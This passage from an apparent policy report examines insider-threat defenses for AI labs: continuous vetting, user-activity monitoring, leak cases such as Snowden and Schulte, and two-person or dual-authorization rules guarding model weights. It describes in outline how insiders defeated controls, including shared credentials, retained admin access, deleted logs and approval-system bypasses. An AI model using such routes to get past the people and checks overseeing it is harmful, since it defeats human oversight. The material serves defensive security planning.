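One important source of information for continuous vetting is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and sends a notice if police anywhere in the country submit matching prints after an arrest. The government began extending it to most contractor staff only in February 2026, according to DCSA's *Industry DISS Automated Provisioning Initiative*.

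A match in one of these databases produces an alert. An analyst checks that the alert concerns the right person, is new and is serious enough to pursue. The person's security office may then ask for an explanation, and investigators can gather more facts if the explanation does not settle the matter. An adjudicator then decides the case under the same 13 guidelines that apply to new applicants. The agency can suspend the person's access in the meantime.

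Continuous vetting finds problems much sooner than periodic reinvestigation did. If a problem is equally likely to arise at any point in the cycle, reinvestigation every ten years finds it five years late on average, and reinvestigation every five years finds it two and a half years late. Alexis's 2010 arrest could have gone unnoticed for nearly seven years.

### Self-reporting under SEAD 3

Records leave out much of what security officials want to know, so Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), in force since 2017, requires cleared people to report some of it themselves. Everyone the directive covers must report personal foreign travel in advance, contact with anyone they suspect of working for a foreign intelligence service, and close continuing relationships with foreign citizens. People with clearances must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, treatment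 for alcohol or drug abuse, and attempts to blackmail them or draw secrets out of them. Those with Top Secret access must disclose more, including foreign bank accounts, new housemates and windfalls of $10,000 or more.

The directive also requires people to report warning signs about colleagues, including unexplained wealth, drug use, and signs of mental illness that could affect how they protect secrets. But the companies that employed Alexis already had a similar duty under their contracts. HP's managers told Navy investigators that no employee had ever reported another to them, and that they knew of no adverse report from The Experts about anyone. A new directive does not remove people's reluctance to damage a colleague's career over something that may turn out to be minor.

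The duty to report foreign contacts is useful even though a spy will not volunteer a meeting with a foreign intelligence officer. It gives an honest employee a routine way to mention an odd approach at a conference. It also makes concealment itself a violation, so an agency that discovers an unreported relationship can act without proving espionage.

### Enrollment, alerts and a growing backlog

Enrollment has gone well for people with clearances. Roughly four million were in the system by January 2025, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025). About 948,000 enrollees, a quarter of the total, are contractor employees, a DCSA official said in remarks covered by ExecutiveGov.

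The government has been slower to enroll other federal workers. Between April and June 2026, continuous vetting covered 78% of everyone the government vets, and 54% of people in positions of public trust that do not involve national security. The Performance Accountability Council had planned to finish enrolling the public trust group by September 2025, but now expects to cover everyone by September 2028. DCSA stopped offering traditional reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

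Continuous vetting produces few alerts per person but many in total. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, put the rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred enrollees in the last quarter of 2025. An alert is new if neither the enrollee nor anyone else had already reported the matter. At that rate, four million enrollees would produce about 45,000 new alerts a quarter.

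Someone has to resolve the alerts that continuous vetting produces. The Performance Accountability Council reported that the number of alert cases waiting for an investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. A contractor's security chief complained that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs. Detection has become faster, but until an alert is resolved, a risky person keeps their access or an innocent one remains under suspicion.

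The council's reports for that quarter include the number of alerts but not the number of people who lost a clearance because of one. Most agencies that GAO surveyed said that continuous vetting had reduced risk, saved money or brought other benefits, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*. That is the opinion of agencies that run or use the system, but the council rated progress on managing risk as "Poor," citing delays in improving continuous vetting. A fuller version for people in national security jobs should arrive in fiscal 2028, if the IT system it depends on is ready.

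An AI lab with 2,000 employees and the same alert rate would have about 90 new alerts a year. The number could be lower, since its staff might have fewer debts than soldiers do. Even 90 alerts would be far easier to handle than the 320 false alarms from a sensitive polygraph, and someone can check whether an alert about an arrest or a bankruptcy is accurate.

### Delays and costs of the IT system

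In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had broken into OPM's systems and compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people. The next year the Defense Department began building the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) to replace those systems, and expected to finish in 2019. According to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026), the department missed that date and several later ones, then stopped development in early 2024 to make a new plan. It now intends to modernize the old systems rather than replace them entirely, and to finish in fiscal 2027.

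By the end of fiscal 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion, about $1.1 billion of it on NBIS and the rest on keeping the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031. GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable but the schedule still unreliable.

A lab would not need a system as large as NBIS, which has to serve most federal agencies and more than 13,000 outside organizations. The OPM breach is more relevant to a lab, because a foreign intelligence service could use files on employees' debts, arrests and foreign relatives to decide whom to approach. A lab that collected such files would have to guard them about as carefully as its research.

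### Spies with clean records

Neither of the council's reports for April to June 2026 credits continuous vetting with catching a spy, and no well-known espionage case began with one of its alerts. An agency might keep such a success secret, but successes are also hard to find because spies are rare. In Herbig's data, fewer than two cleared Americans a year began spying between 1990 and 2015. Even if every one of them had set off an alert, today's system would produce roughly 100,000 alerts for each spy.

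Continuous vetting is better suited to finding people with financial or legal problems, some of whom might later sell secrets. It could plausibly have flagged Ames's money troubles or his later wealth. But a spy who acts out of conviction, as Ana Montes did, may pay her bills and stay out of trouble with the police, so automated checks would find nothing.

The cases at AI companies support the same conclusion. Linwei Ding's long stay in China would have appeared in government travel records, but the trip alone might not have seemed suspicious. His Chinese company was more revealing, though American credit and court records would not normally show it. A credit check probably would not have flagged Xuechen Li, who by xAI's account had just made millions from its stock. In both cases, the best evidence was in the employer's own systems, and monitoring work computers might have found it.

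### Records a company can buy

Commercial screening firms already sell employers some of the same checks, including monitoring for new arrests and court cases. The employee has to consent, and consumer-report law restricts how the employer may use the results. Other records are available only to the government.

| Source | Can a private AI lab get it? |
|---|---|
| Credit reports, bankruptcies, court judgments | Yes, with consent |
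| Local arrest and court records | Often, with consent, but coverage varies by place |
| FBI criminal history and Rap Back notices | Only if a law gives that kind of employer access |
| Border crossings | No, though it can require staff to report travel |
| Banks' reports of suspicious transactions | No |
| Terrorism watchlists and intelligence files | No |
| Reports from employees and their colleagues | Yes, from its own staff |

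Alexis's case shows how little a basic commercial check can reveal. HP required The Experts to test him for drugs and to search his driving record and criminal convictions. The Experts did so in 2012 and 2013 and found nothing of concern, because police had arrested him three times but no court had convicted him. A service that reported arrests might have found more.

The Experts learned far more from its own travel coordinator and one call to his mother. A lab can collect that kind of information without a government database, but its employees have to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to suspend access while someone investigates.

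## Insider threat programs and the monitoring of cleared staff

Since 2011 the US government has required agencies that handle classified information to run an insider threat program, an office that combines information scattered among computer logs, badge records, personnel files and the memories of colleagues. These sources reveal far more about what people do at work than court records and credit reports do. An AI lab could copy such a program more easily than a background investigation, because the program relies mostly on the employer's own data.

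### From Manning's leak to the minimum standards

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, an organization that publishes leaked documents. She had copied them from classified networks onto discs. The Army found out only because Manning told a stranger online about the leak and the stranger reported her.

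After the leak, the White House formed a committee whose proposals became Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed on October 7, 2011. Agencies had opened their networks to one another after the September 11 attacks so that analysts could connect scattered clues, and Obama did not want to undo that. The order, reprinted in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), therefore deals with sharing secrets as well as protecting them. Every agency that uses classified networks must set up an insider threat program, assess its own compliance each year, and appoint a senior official to oversee both the sharing and the protection of secrets. The programs must not try to deter or detect whistleblowing that the law protects.

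The order also created a task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write minimum standards. The White House issued them in November 2012. There are 26, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), and they require each agency to do the following:

- put a senior official in charge of the program
- train the program's staff, including in privacy law
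- give the program access to records from across the agency
- monitor what people do on classified networks
- teach cleared employees to recognize and report warning signs, within 30 days of starting and every year after that
- bring all this information together in one place, analyze it and respond

Agencies usually call the office that does the analysis a hub. It can draw on personnel security files, polygraph reports, travel records, foreign contact reports, disciplinary files and payroll records, which show whether a court has ordered part of someone's wages withheld to pay a debt. A hub can be as simple as a working group whose members bring paper files to a meeting and still meet the standard.

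User activity monitoring means recording and analyzing what individuals do on an organization's computers. Ordinary audit logs show that someone logged in, opened a file or printed it. The government's standard for monitoring goes further and requires software that can:

- record keystrokes
- capture the full content of emails, chats and data transfers
- take pictures of the screen
- follow a file even if someone renames or moves it
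- send an alert when a user does something that analysts have defined as suspicious

At Google, Linwei Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting confidential data into a notes application before uploading it. Software that met the government's monitoring standard would probably have recorded the pasting, but someone would still have had to review the record.

The standards require this monitoring only on classified networks, but some agencies have extended it to unclassified ones. Cleared employees sign an agreement that the agency may monitor them and use the results against them in court. The task force also advises agencies to hide the details of the alerts from their IT staff, who have the widest access and know best how to get around controls. Several programs have supervisors or outsiders review what the monitoring analysts look at.

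### How the duty reached contractors

According to Jehl's *Insider Threat Programs*, the Defense Department extended the requirement to contractors later, on May 18, 2016, when it changed its manual for companies with access to classified information and gave them until November 30 to set up programs. The requirement is now part of federal regulations, at 32 CFR 117. Under *§ 117.7 Procedures*, a company's top manager must appoint a senior official with a clearance to run the program. The company must inspect its program at least once a year, and the top manager must certify in writing that it has done so. Government reviewers then check the company's work, sometimes without notice.

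The program must gather information from across the company, including human resources, security and legal staff, but DCSA's *ISL 2016-02* (2016) allows the effort to vary with the company's size. The company must also monitor user activity on any classified computer system, according to *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for the companies it oversees.

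The insider threat rules for government contractors protect classified information only. An AI lab with a classified contract would need a program for the people and computers involved in that contract, but it would not have to monitor the systems that hold its own model weights and research. Thousands of contractors already have to run such programs, which shows that private companies can do so.

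### Following one alert

Suppose a cleared engineer who normally opens a few dozen files a day copies 3,000 to a portable drive late one evening. The agency's analysts have set a trigger for large transfers to portable drives, so the monitoring software sends the hub an alert with a record of what was on the engineer's screen.

An analyst first looks for an innocent explanation. Personnel records may show that the engineer has just moved to a team that is transferring its archive, in which case the matter ends. If not, the analyst checks badge records, recent travel, reported foreign contacts and any disciplinary history. Each might mean little alone, but a late-night transfer is much more worrying if the engineer resigned that morning and took an unreported trip abroad.

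If the concern is serious enough, the hub opens a preliminary inquiry, using its own staff or trained investigators elsewhere in the agency. Written procedures are supposed to protect the engineer's privacy, prevent retaliation against whistleblowers and keep the inquiry from spoiling evidence that a prosecutor might need. The hub then consults the agency's lawyers on whether to hand the case over. Section 811 of a 1994 law requires agencies to tell the FBI if classified information may have reached a foreign power. Lesser problems go to the security office, human resources or an employee assistance program. The hub records every outcome and, in a well-run program, uses it to adjust the triggers.

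A company could do nearly all of this, and it can call the FBI, as any crime victim can. But the process fails if nobody has set the right trigger, if an analyst accepts a poor explanation, or if a manager will not act on a good inquiry. Four later cases show how often each of these failures happens.

### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contract systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. In July 2012 he began copying large numbers of classified files. In May 2013 he told his supervisor that he needed treatment for epilepsy, then flew to Hong Kong. He gave documents about American surveillance to journalists, who began publishing them in June.

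The most detailed official account of Snowden's disclosures is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). It is openly hostile to Snowden, and the committee's staff did not interview him or the people likely to testify at a trial. Its findings about the NSA's own systems are easier to trust because they embarrass the government.

Snowden needed no advanced skills to collect the documents, using two common programs for downloading web pages in bulk that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators. He also used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials so that he could reach files he was not allowed to see. One of those colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned. The committee put the total he took at about 1.5 million documents. By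 August 2016, the press had published or mentioned fewer than one in a thousand of them.

In 2012 another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was much fuller than most people's and asked him why. Snowden gave a reason that fit his job. The colleague had noticed a sign of the theft while it was happening, but had no easy way to check Snowden's answer.

The committee concluded that the NSA could have greatly reduced or stopped the theft with three fairly simple measures that it lacked: automatically detecting misuse of the bulk downloaders, disabling portable drives for people who didn't need them, and requiring two people to transfer data to such drives. Dawn's *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013) reports that, according to current and former officials who spoke to Reuters, the NSA had also failed to install its newest anti-leak software in Hawaii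 before Snowden arrived at his last job there. Time's *NSA Didn't Have Latest Anti-Leak Software Installed at Snowden Site* reports that the site did not have enough bandwidth to run the software properly. The government had developed it in response to Manning's leak.

Vetting had failed as well. USIS, the contractor accused of skipping reviews of its investigations, completed a routine reinvestigation of Snowden in 2011 without speaking to his former CIA supervisors, who had repeatedly counseled him about his behavior. The CIA refused to let him back into its systems because of an entry in a shared clearance database. The NSA had checked the same database before the entry appeared and did not learn of the entry at the time.

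The NSA then drew up a list of improvements, including a two-person rule for data transfers. In August 2016, more than three years after the first news stories, four items on the list were still unfinished. That month, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges or fully installed the technology to monitor them.

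### Harold Martin

The FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, in August 2016. He had been taking classified material home for about 20 years while working for a series of companies. Prosecutors said agents found some 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified, and piles of paper in his house, car and shed. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defense information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Prosecutors never charged him with giving any of it to anyone.

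Strange messages from a Twitter account led investigators to Martin. Computer monitoring could have recorded him printing documents or copying files, but his job involved handling secrets every day, so much of what he did on his computer would have looked normal. Once he had a printout in his bag, only a search at the exit would have stopped him from taking it out. Either nobody searched him on the days he carried material out, or the searches missed it.

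Martin seems to have been a hoarder, a kind of insider that programs designed to catch spies can easily overlook. He was still dangerous, because a foreign intelligence service could have stolen the classified material from his shed far more easily than from the NSA.

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's development network

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing descriptions of the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that an employee had stolen at least 180 gigabytes of data, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, in the spring of 2016. The agency could not narrow the range because it did not monitor users on the network where its programmers built the tools, and it kept poor server records.

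The programmers shared administrator passwords. They could use portable drives without effective controls and had indefinite access to old data. Most of the tools were not in separate compartments. The investigators blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security." The CIA's own rules for such a network allowed all this, even though the national standards had called for monitoring on all classified networks since 2012.

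The CIA didn't discover the theft until WikiLeaks announced it a year later. The investigators wrote that if the thief had given the data to a foreign government instead, the agency might still not have known. An AI lab could also remain unaware of a theft, because a state that stole a model's weights would have good reason to keep it secret.

The investigators judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools. That folder was better protected than the rest of the network and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. This supports the argument for keeping model weights, which are also very large, on a few guarded systems.

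The published version of the findings does not name the thief. The Washington Times (2020) reported that prosecutors had mentioned the findings in the case against Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for other crimes. According to prosecutors, managers had taken away some of his administrator privileges after he feuded with a colleague, but he had secretly kept another way in. He used it to restore his access, copy the backups and delete log files.

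Schulte's managers therefore knew they had a problem with him and had tried to limit what he could do. The CIA's investigators found that the agency had failed to recognize warning signs or coordinate its response. Medical staff, human resources, security, counterintelligence and managers did not share information well enough, which is the problem that insider threat hubs are supposed to solve. If someone had revoked all his access at once and checked that it was gone, the theft would have been much harder, even without monitoring software.

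### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began posting classified documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in 2022 on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread to more public parts of the internet. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

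The Air Force's inspector general found that people in Teixeira's unit had not responded properly to at least four security incidents, according to CBS News. Supervisors had caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and looking at material he did not need for his job. They told him to stop, but he continued. They did not know that he was posting documents online.

A few members of Teixeira's unit knew more than the others and deliberately withheld the full details because they feared security officials might overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had come forward, officials would probably have restricted his access and shortened the leak by several months. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people.

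Technology played some part, since his job gave him access to a large intelligence network that he had little reason to browse. But people had noticed him, and they were legally required to report what they saw. They chose a gentler response than reporting, as did the managers who employed Aaron Alexis, the Navy Yard gunman, and who had a similar duty. In both cases the gentler response seemed kind to the person involved, and each manager had seen only part of the problem.

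### How well detection software works

Monitoring software did not expose Manning or any of the four insiders who came after her. That is weak evidence about how well it works in general, because leaks become famous when nobody stops them. A fair test would compare how many insiders the software catches, how many it misses, and how many innocent people it flags, but agencies publish almost nothing on these.

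*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a review for the nuclear industry, explains that there are too few known insiders to train a detector or test it properly. Developers have to rely on substitute measures of success, which may not carry over to a real workplace.

Researchers often substitute artificial data for real records. Many test their detectors on a Carnegie Mellon University dataset in which the simulated employees of an imaginary company send email, browse the web and plug in drives. In one popular version, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious, a far larger share than at any real employer. The simulated behavior is also probably more regular than real office life. A high score on this data shows that a detector can find the patterns the dataset's designers planted.

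*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator et al., 2013) describes one of the few tests on real records, from a large company with about 5,500 monitored computer users. A separate team secretly added invented insider activity to two months of genuine logs. The best results reached 0.979 on the accuracy index also used for the polygraph, well above the 0.90 that the National Research Council generously assumed for polygraph tests. This is encouraging, but the malicious behavior was invented, and 0.979 was the highest score among many methods and scenarios.

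Even accurate monitoring software creates a lot of work for analysts, because malicious insiders are so rare that most alarms will be false. An AI lab with 2,000 employees has about 500,000 person-days of computer use a year. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand of them, analysts would have about 500 false alarms to clear each year, or two every working day. A small team could manage that if each alarm came with enough information to settle it quickly. If the software wrongly flagged one in a hundred, there would be 5,000 false alarms a year, and analysts would probably start closing them without much thought.

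Automated tools can be quite good at catching clear violations, such as sending restricted files outside the organization, according to *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. They are much less reliable at predicting who will become an insider threat. Many lists of behavioral warning signs seem to be based on little more than guesswork, and software cannot monitor what people do away from their computers. Software is therefore better suited to protecting a lab's model weights, where almost any unplanned copy is a violation, than to detecting that a researcher has begun describing training methods to a friend at another company.

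Newer AI systems may help with some of this, because a language model can read messages and documents that older tools could only count, and can combine records from several systems for an analyst. Baweja and colleagues expect such systems to find patterns that people miss, but recommend using them only to support human decisions. People tend to trust a computer even when it is wrong, and many AI systems cannot give a clear reason for flagging someone. A mistaken flag could end an employee's career. An AI system that has read everyone's messages and personnel files would also be a valuable target for a spy.

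### An insider caught within weeks

Reality Winner's case is the best-known example of investigators using records to identify a leaker quickly. In May 2017 Winner, a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, printed a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to a news website. A reporter showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine. According to the FBI's affidavit, the NSA looked up who had printed the report and found six people. Only Winner had used her work computer to email the website. Agents arrested her on June 3, less than a month after she printed the report and two days before the website published it.

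The NSA did not flag Reality Winner's printing as suspicious, and the document still got out. But the agency used its logs to narrow thousands of possible suspects to six within days, and Winner had no chance to take more. Chelsea Manning, whose access to classified networks was tracked much less closely, had months to take documents. Good records may also discourage leaks by people who know about the records, though nobody has measured how many people they discourage.

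Other early successes are harder to document. An agency that moves a troubled employee to another job, or helps one with a gambling debt, may have prevented a theft without knowing it. Agencies also keep some successes secret, although they have reason to publicize them when they ask Congress for money. The shortage of public examples is therefore only mild evidence that such successes are rare.

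### Missing controls and ignored warnings

Some of these failures were technical. The CIA could have banned shared passwords, and the NSA could have disabled portable drives. Companies can also buy monitoring software, and the National Insider Threat Task Force notes that several commercial products meet the government's standard. But money alone is not enough. After the Snowden leaks, the NSA had a large budget and an obvious reason to hurry, and it still spent more than three years on its list. The CIA's investigators blamed "resource choices and cultural resistance" for the slow spread of monitoring to its specialized networks. Engineers at an AI lab may also resist such controls, which slow down their work and may seem like a sign of distrust.

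Lab managers could easily repeat the other kind of failure, which is seeing a warning and not acting on it effectively. Teixeira's supervisors had clearances, annual training and a legal duty to report, but they kept the matter within the unit. A lab's managers usually have no such legal duty. They may also be reluctant to accuse a researcher whom a rival would gladly hire, or whose departure would delay a model.

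A company has one advantage over the government. It can suspend an employee's access to sensitive systems within minutes and restore it the next day, with an apology, if the concern was mistaken. Colleagues may be more willing to report a worry if they know the likely result is a short pause and a conversation. RUSI's commentary describes colleagues and managers as "often the best (or only) detectors of insider risk," but adds that they need to know what to look for and to trust the people they report to. At a lab, the people who receive these reports should probably not answer to the manager of the team involved, because that manager has the most to lose from a delay.

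A lab could use Senator and colleagues' method to check whether these measures work. Without warning the security team, it could ask a trusted employee to copy a set of dummy files or behave oddly around a restricted project. It could then measure how long it takes someone to notice, and how much longer it takes to cut off the employee's access.

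## Two-person rules

A two-person rule aims to prevent insiders from doing harm by requiring two people to carry out a sensitive action. Monitoring software only records what an insider does, and somebody usually reads the record afterward. Under a two-person rule, the organization does not have to predict which of its people will turn against it, but it does have to ensure that anyone who does needs a partner and that partners are hard to find. The best-known version protects nuclear weapons, and some technology companies have built their own versions in software.

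### Two people at a nuclear weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task, so a guard who does not understand the technician's work would not count.

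Under a 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction, each unit identifies "no-lone zones," where nobody may be alone, and limits entry to people who qualify. Qualifying requires training in nuclear safety and security and certification under the military's reliability program. A Department of Energy order requires each person to be in a position to see a mistake, so a qualified partner in the next room does not satisfy the rule.

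Equipment can also enforce the rule, so that a tired or careless crew cannot skip it. In American missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, according to *Two-man rule*, an entry on The President and the Bomb, a website about nuclear command.

The manual also requires units to use as few people as the operation needs. A separate Department of Defense directive bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that can reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for information about how someone could set off a weapon without authorization, so the ban keeps the people who best understand how to defeat the controls from working on the weapons.

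According to the extracts in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, Air Force crews may break the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. War exercises do not qualify. Even in an emergency, nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

The government similarly keeps its most sensitive cryptographic keys in safes with two locks, and no one person may know both combinations. The Navy spy John Walker sold the Soviet Union keys of a kind that a custodian can photograph alone.

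Cryptographers can also split the key, using a method called secret sharing. Five people might each hold one piece, and any three could rebuild the key, but two would learn nothing about it by combining their pieces. An AI lab could encrypt a model's weights with a key split this way. The protection would end once a computer had rebuilt the key to run the model, because anyone who controlled that computer could copy the key or the weights.

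### The NSA's reforms after Snowden

Edward Snowden was able to collect and copy NSA files alone. In June 2013 the agency began reforms that eventually numbered 40, one of which required two people for access to data centers and machine rooms. For system administrators' work on the computers, the plan listed "two-stage authentication," which normally means that one person passes an extra login check, not that a second person is present.

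In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 reforms, and Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check. The audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), was secret until 2017, when a partly redacted version came out and FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported on it. The auditors visited four sites and examined seven reforms they considered especially important.

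| Reform | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| New system for administrators' access levels | Done |
| Count of system administrators | Done |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not fully in place |
| Fewer privileged users | Number rose |
| Fewer people allowed to use removable media for data transfers | Number rose |

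At three of the four sites, auditors from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys, and it did not supervise people closely enough inside. Two people might enter a room together, as the rule required, and then work out of each other's sight next to unlocked servers. That would fall well short of the nuclear standard, under which each person can see and understand what the other is doing.

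The NSA also struggled to count the people it was trying to restrict. Before the leak, it had tracked privileged users in a spreadsheet that officials no longer had. After the leak, it removed some users' privileges, made them reapply, and reported a reduction, but the number of privileged users rose steadily as people enrolled again. The agency did something similar with staff who could move data on removable media, one of the main risks Snowden had exposed. It compared the number of new applications with an earlier estimate it could not support, and declared that reform complete too.

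The auditors blamed the lack of a plan for carrying out the reforms and measuring progress. The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after a serious breach, that it had greatly reduced its risks, and that no organization could eliminate them. The auditors agreed with the last point but did not change their findings.

The audit covered only seven reforms, chosen because they mattered most, so the other 33 may have gone better. It also provides little evidence of how well a two-person rule works when an agency applies it fully. But it shows how easily managers can report a rule as complete while the equipment it should protect is unsecured. An AI lab's security team would need to test the rule at the servers that hold the weights and know exactly how many people can access them.

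### Dual authorization in software

When software enforces a two-person rule, security engineers call it dual authorization. Suppose a researcher at an AI lab needs to copy a model's weights to a new group of servers. A well-designed system would work roughly like this:

1. The researcher logs in with a physical security key and files a request that names the files, the destination and the reason.
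2. The system chooses an approver who understands the work but does not report to the researcher or depend on the project's success.
3. The approver reads the request and signs it with a separate security key. The signature is a cryptographic code that stops matching if anyone changes the request afterward.
4. The storage system checks that both signatures are valid and come from different people. It then releases only the named files, to the named destination, for a limited time.
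5. A separate system records the request, the approval and the copying in a log that neither person can edit or delete.

The same steps can protect important code, such as the program that decides who may read the weights. An engineer submits a change, and the servers will not run it until someone else has approved that exact version.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, a company document last updated in 2024, describes a working system that enforces a two-person rule. Borg is the software that assigns jobs to Google's servers. For most of Google's code, at least one engineer other than the author has to approve a change. An isolated system turns the approved code into a program and signs a certificate that records which code went into it. Before Borg starts a job that handles sensitive data, it checks the certificate against the rules for that service. Borg blocks the job if the program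 breaks those rules, even if the employee who submitted it normally has permission to start jobs. Google repeats the check at least once a day while a job runs.

Two-person rules for users' data are meant to prevent any employee from reaching it alone, whether that person is malicious or has lost control of an account. Google's guide to building secure systems describes code review as a form of multi-party authorization. These controls would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied designs that his job allowed him to read.

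Anthropic applies dual authorization to model weights. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, its May 2025 announcement of stronger safeguards, lists the measure among more than 100 security controls. According to an accompanying Anthropic report, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically.

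Google's reviewer approves a particular piece of code, whereas Anthropic's approver, as the company describes it, gives a person temporary access. That person could file a request that looks honest and then misuse the access before it expires. The nuclear two-person rule prevents this by requiring the second person to stay until the work is finished. A lab could come closer to that rule by having the approver authorize a single specific command, or by letting researchers run approved programs on the weights but not copy the weights.

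Anthropic's 2025 standard did not promise protection against "sophisticated insiders," whom the company defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Two-party control makes theft harder for these people, but Anthropic did not claim it would stop them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy requires protection against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

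### Ways around the second person

Emergencies create one way around dual authorization. When a service fails, engineers may have to run code that nobody has reviewed, so Google lets them override the check if they give a reason. The system then saves a copy of the code and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service. These teams would probably discover abuse, but perhaps too late to stop a theft. An AI lab could set a firmer limit, as the nuclear rules do, on copying a complete set of weights to an outside computer, since an emergency would almost never require it.

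Permanent exceptions may matter more, because people use them every day. Google exempts some services and does not always require human review of machine learning code before it runs, because researchers change that code often. It uses other controls instead. At an AI lab, much of the work is changing machine learning code rapidly, so an exception that is minor for Google could cover most of the lab's research. In its report, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to and bypasses of its controls as work still to do.

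The administrators of the approval system can also defeat it, because anyone who can edit the list of approvers or switch off the signature check can approve their own requests. Google therefore requires someone else to review changes to a service's rules, as it does for changes to code. A lab could also follow the idea behind the Sigma 14 ban and deny access to the weights to anyone who maintains the approval system. Without such limits, an administrator could restore their own access and delete log files, as Joshua Schulte did at the CIA.

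Shared credentials let one person look like two. Snowden persuaded colleagues to give him theirs, and one of Ding's colleagues scanned his badge for him. Physical security keys make sharing harder, though an employee can still lend one to a friend.

Other credentials may bypass the approval system. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic closed it on the day it confirmed the problem. Nobody took any weights, which were protected by two-party control, but that control did not cover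 every way of using the model.

### The chance of finding an accomplice

How well dual authorization works depends heavily on who chooses the approver and whether approvers read requests before approving them. Suppose 200 custodians at a lab can request or approve access to the weights. Two of them conspire to steal a model, and one files a request. If the system picks the approver at random from the other 199, it picks the accomplice about 0.5% of the time. If the requester can choose the approver, the accomplice can approve the request every time.

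Now suppose the system picks the approver at random, but honest approvers grant 30% of requests without reading them. The thief succeeds if the approver is the accomplice (0.5%) or is honest but doesn't read the request (30% of the remaining 99.5%). The thief's total chance of success is about 30%, nearly the same as it would be without an accomplice.

| Approval rule | Honest approvers who sign unread | Chance that a malicious request succeeds |
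|---|---|---|
| One approver, chosen by the requester | Any share | 100% |
| One approver, chosen at random | None | 0.5% |
| One approver, chosen at random | 30% | 30% |
| Two approvers, chosen at random | 30% each | 9% |
| Two approvers, chosen at random | 55% each | 30% |

These figures assume that an honest approver who reads a malicious request always rejects it. That is optimistic, because a clever insider will have a good explanation, as Snowden did when a colleague asked about his overfull drive. The figures also cover only one attempt. With one random approver and a 30% careless rate, a thief who could try again after a refusal would have about a 66% chance of succeeding within three attempts. A lab can prevent this by having its security team investigate every refusal.

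The 30% figure is an assumption, and real rates probably vary with the number of requests. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) describes how three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee in 2012. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking. An approver who sees dozens of routine requests a day may become just as careless, so reducing the number of requests could improve security more than adding another approver.

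Reducing the number of custodians helps too. If each custodian has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, a group of 200 has about a 60% chance of containing at least two compromised people. For a group of 20, the chance is less than 2%.

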